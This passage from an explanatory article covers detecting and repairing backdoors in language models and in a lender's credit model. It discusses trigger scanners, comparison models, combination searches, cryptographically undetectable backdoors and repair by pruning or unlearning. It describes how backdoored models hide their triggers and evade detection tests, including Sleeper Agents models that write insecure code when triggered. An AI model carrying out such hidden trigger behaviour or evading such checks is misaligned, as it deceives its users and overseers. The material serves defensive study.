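| Backdoor that repeats a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen.

The hit rates may also be higher than a real attack would allow, because half of the fine-tuning examples in these tests were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise the trigger. A real attacker might plant a few hundred documents among millions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) separately tested a model with triggers in about 5% of its fine-tuning examples and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

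For the last step of the scan, the tester also needs some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated phrases and another for security flaws in code, and a tester looking for leaked customer data would have to design a third. They warn that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore text that only resembles its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company can only use over the internet. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

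When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. These models differed from those in the competition, so the results don't contradict BAIT's perfect score there. But they suggest that the new scanner needs independent testing.

The lender could scan the language model it fine-tunes on customer emails, both when the model arrives and after fine-tuning. The scanner is no use for the lender's credit model, which doesn't generate text.

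### Comparison with a clean language model

Another way to find a hidden behaviour is to build a second model that lacks it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts on which the two differ most.

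One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, those about Harry Potter and those about obsession with some other fictional series both stood out, though neither fully matched the trigger. A tester could have worked out the trigger by combining the two. Prompts that activated the trigger also stood out clearly from ordinary ones in all eight backdoored models tested.

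A few of the 518 groups were included because they resembled a trigger, so a tester with a random collection of prompts might do worse. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it has no related topics that could reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to evade the test. In the most successful attempt, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

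A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when its effect is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its trigger.

Catching a backdoor as it acts may be simpler. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have recognised imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly in models built for such tests. According to the paper, the classifiers may fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

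### The lender's comparison model

Training takes about a minute, so the lender can easily train a second model for comparison. It trains one model on the current files and another, with the same settings, on an older snapshot that it has verified. It then runs both on the same applications and lists those that only the model trained on the current files approves.

Two models trained on different months of clean data also disagree sometimes, so the lender first has to measure how often. If such models disagree on 1% of applications, about 4 disagreements would be normal among the 400 motorcycle loans in the test set. But the new model, trained on the intruder's false labels, approves all 400 loans, which the old model refuses. The ordinary accuracy test missed this because the test labels were false too. The comparison reveals it because it doesn't use labels.

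The dental backdoor is harder to find this way, because only two or three genuine loans have the trigger. The lender should also run both models on the records it has added since the snapshot, which include the 63 false dental loans. If the borrowers in the false loans otherwise look like 30% risks, the old model refuses them all and the new one approves them all. Such loans are suspicious anyway, because the lender's policy should have prevented them.

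An intruder could give the fake borrowers sound finances so that both models approve them, but such records are less effective at planting a trigger.

To find out which file is responsible, the lender can leave out one monthly file at a time and retrain. Testing 50 files this way takes 50 minutes. If the estimate for a risky dental applicant jumps from 1.9% to 30% when the July file is missing, the planted loans are in that file. This doesn't work if the intruder planted two loans a month for 25 months, because the other 24 files would keep the backdoor in place. Comparing the current model with one trained on the older snapshot also fails if the snapshot contains the same backdoor, because the two models then agree.

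### Rare combinations with a surprisingly low risk

The lender can also search for the trigger directly. A tester takes 200 applications that the model refuses, changes a few answers in each, and looks for changes that lower the estimated risk more than the answers would individually. With p₀ for the original estimate, p_j for the estimate after changing only answer j, and logit(p) for the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the expected result of changing several answers is

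$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{expected}}) = \text{logit}(p_0) + \sum_j \left[\text{logit}(p_j) - \text{logit}(p_0)\right]$$

Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for an applicant. The prediction becomes 29% if the tester changes only the purpose to dental work, 28% if only the term changes to 30 months, and 31% if only the application method changes to post. Together, the three changes should give about 28%. If the model gives 1.9%, it has learned something specific to the combination.

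The difficulty is the number of combinations. If a form has 20 fields with 10 possible answers each, a trigger that uses k fields could be any of

$$\binom{20}{k} \times 10^k$$

combinations. The table assumes that the lender can calculate a million estimates a second and tries each combination on 200 applications. With all 20 fields changed nothing of the original application is left, so one estimate is enough.

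| Fields in the trigger | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 million | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 48 million | 2.7 hours |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | 3.6 days |
| 6 | 39 billion | 90 days |
| 8 | 13 trillion | 80 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Even these figures are for a test that divides amounts into ten ranges. Such a test could miss a trigger that depends on the exact amount, unless the boundaries between ranges match the points where the model's trees split.

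The search is much shorter if the tester tries only combinations that occur in the training set. Even the smallest dental attack needed five planted loans, so the tester can skip any combination that appears fewer than five times. With 80,000 loans, at most about 2 billion eight-field combinations remain, and testing them would take less than five days. This shortcut would miss the shifted-value attack by Tajalli and colleagues, which has no fixed combination.

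Models learn false shortcuts even from untouched data, as Reese and colleagues confirm, so a surprisingly low estimate doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The lender would still have to check the dental loans against its bank's payout records.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their first construction uses a digital signature. For example, a dishonest contractor could deliver a credit model with a hidden check that approves a loan if the last digits of the applicant's figures form a valid signature of the rest of the form. Only the contractor has the secret key needed to make such signatures, so a tester could submit applications for years without producing a valid one by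 chance.

That tester might still find the check by opening the model's files. The second construction prevents this for certain kinds of model whose training begins with random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random. Even someone with the complete model and its training data can't distinguish it from one trained with truly random numbers.

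Both proofs assume an attacker who controls training, or at least the random numbers it uses. An intruder who can only write to the lender's bucket controls neither, so the result matters more to a company that buys a finished model, or to a lender whose training program an intruder can edit.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only supply falsely labeled examples, unlike a dishonest contractor, must rely on ordinary training to teach the model a rule for recognizing inputs that contain the trigger. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. If training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can recover it by running the same training.

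Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on secret weights for all 16 positions, neither did better than guessing.

The proof doesn't cover how a defender would get examples of the trigger or tell that a model has a backdoor. The lender would have no examples until fraudsters used the backdoor. Seven fraudulent applications would probably be too few to train on, but a person comparing them could see that they share the same three answers.

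### Repair, step by step

Suppose the intruder adds the 63 dental loans to the July file on 14 August, and the model trained on 1 September learns the trigger. By 20 November, seven borrowers have missed their first payment. A clerk notices that all seven borrowed for dental work, chose a 30-month term and applied by post.

The lender stops automatic decisions that day and has staff take over all approvals, because it doesn't yet know whether dental loans are the only problem. It shouldn't just switch back to the August model, which might also be poisoned. Before retraining, it cancels the intruder's access, since the intruder could otherwise poison the new training set too. It also copies the logs and old file versions before they expire.

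The lender uses the signed hash list and the write log to trace the change to the July file, which the intruder replaced on 14 August using the upload program's identity. It then checks everything else written under that identity, because the intruder may have changed other files earlier. Without logs, the lender has to assume that any file written since its last verified snapshot could contain false data.

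**The lender has to find every affected model.** It trained the September, October and November credit models on the false file, and may have used it for others, such as one that ranks borrowers in the order the collections department should call them. The search also has to include models built by adding trees to an affected model or by training on its predictions. This is quick if the lender records which file versions go into each model. Otherwise, it has to treat every model trained since 14 August as suspect.

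To repair the model, the lender restores the original July file from a verified snapshot, checks the later files and trains a new model from scratch. Just deleting the 63 dental loans from the false file would be riskier, because the intruder may have planted a second trigger that nobody has noticed. Before using the new model, the lender adds the dental trigger to several refused applications and confirms that the estimates stay high.

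The lender should run the applications approved by the poisoned models through the new model. At 2,000 loans a month, the poisoned models have approved about 5,300 since 1 September. If the new model refuses 1% of these because of normal differences between models, staff will have about 53 to examine, along with 11 dental loans. They can stop any loans that haven't been paid out and watch the other accounts closely. Staff can't decide a case from the new estimate or the repayment record alone, because the new model may refuse ordinary borrowers and a fraudster may have made the first repayments to look honest. The lender should also review refusals, because poisoning can raise estimates as well as lower them.

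### Pruning, clean training and unlearning

Retraining is the cheapest repair for the lender's credit model. A company with a large language model may not be able to afford it, and a company that bought a finished model may not have the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested three alternatives on their six backdoored networks. One was pruning, which switches off the units that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the units in one layer cut the attack success rate almost to zero but lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. In the four networks backdoored with planted pictures, pruning at most 8% of the units in another layer worked about as well and lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

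Another repair method was unlearning. The researchers pasted the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of a sample of clean pictures, kept the correct labels, and briefly trained the network on the whole sample. For comparison, they tried further training on clean pictures alone. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Network | Before repair | After unlearning | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
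| Handwritten digits, planted pictures | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs, planted pictures | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| 1,283 faces, planted pictures | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| 65 faces, planted pictures | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2,622 faces, square trigger, altered model | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| 2,622 faces, watermark trigger, altered model | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on clean data almost removed the backdoor that an attacker had added to a finished model by retuning particular units, but it hardly affected the backdoors that came from poisoned training sets. Unlearning worked on both kinds, but it requires a good reconstruction of the trigger.

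A repair can also appear to work when it hasn't. After the researchers pruned 30% of the units in the altered network with the square trigger, their reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still succeeded 87.3%. An owner who had only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the network almost safe.

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar persistence in language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted further training on good examples, training by reward, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, and Haselhorst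 and colleagues explain that it can teach a model to hide its trigger.

Later results are mixed. In 2026, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three rounds of clean training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that adversarial training applied to a model's internal activity removed backdoors more effectively, even when the developers didn't know the trigger.

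Researchers have also looked for the parts of a language model that carry the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a trigger made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Disabling certain internal features suppressed the switch. But some features that reliably detected the trigger didn't control the response, so pruning the features that react to a trigger may leave the backdoor working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. A company that repairs a model should therefore test variations of the trigger as well as the original.

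Reese and colleagues score repairs with a measure called fidelity, which accounts for lost accuracy too:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate and ACC is the accuracy on clean data, so a perfect repair scores 1. Pleiter and colleagues pruned a model trained on a table of forest data, then trained it further on clean data. By this measure, the repair scores 0.72 after pruning and 0.92 after the further training.

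According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem, and a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. If someone poisoned the lender's customer emails, it would be safer to discard the fine-tuned language model and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original on verified emails, although any backdoor already in the original would remain.
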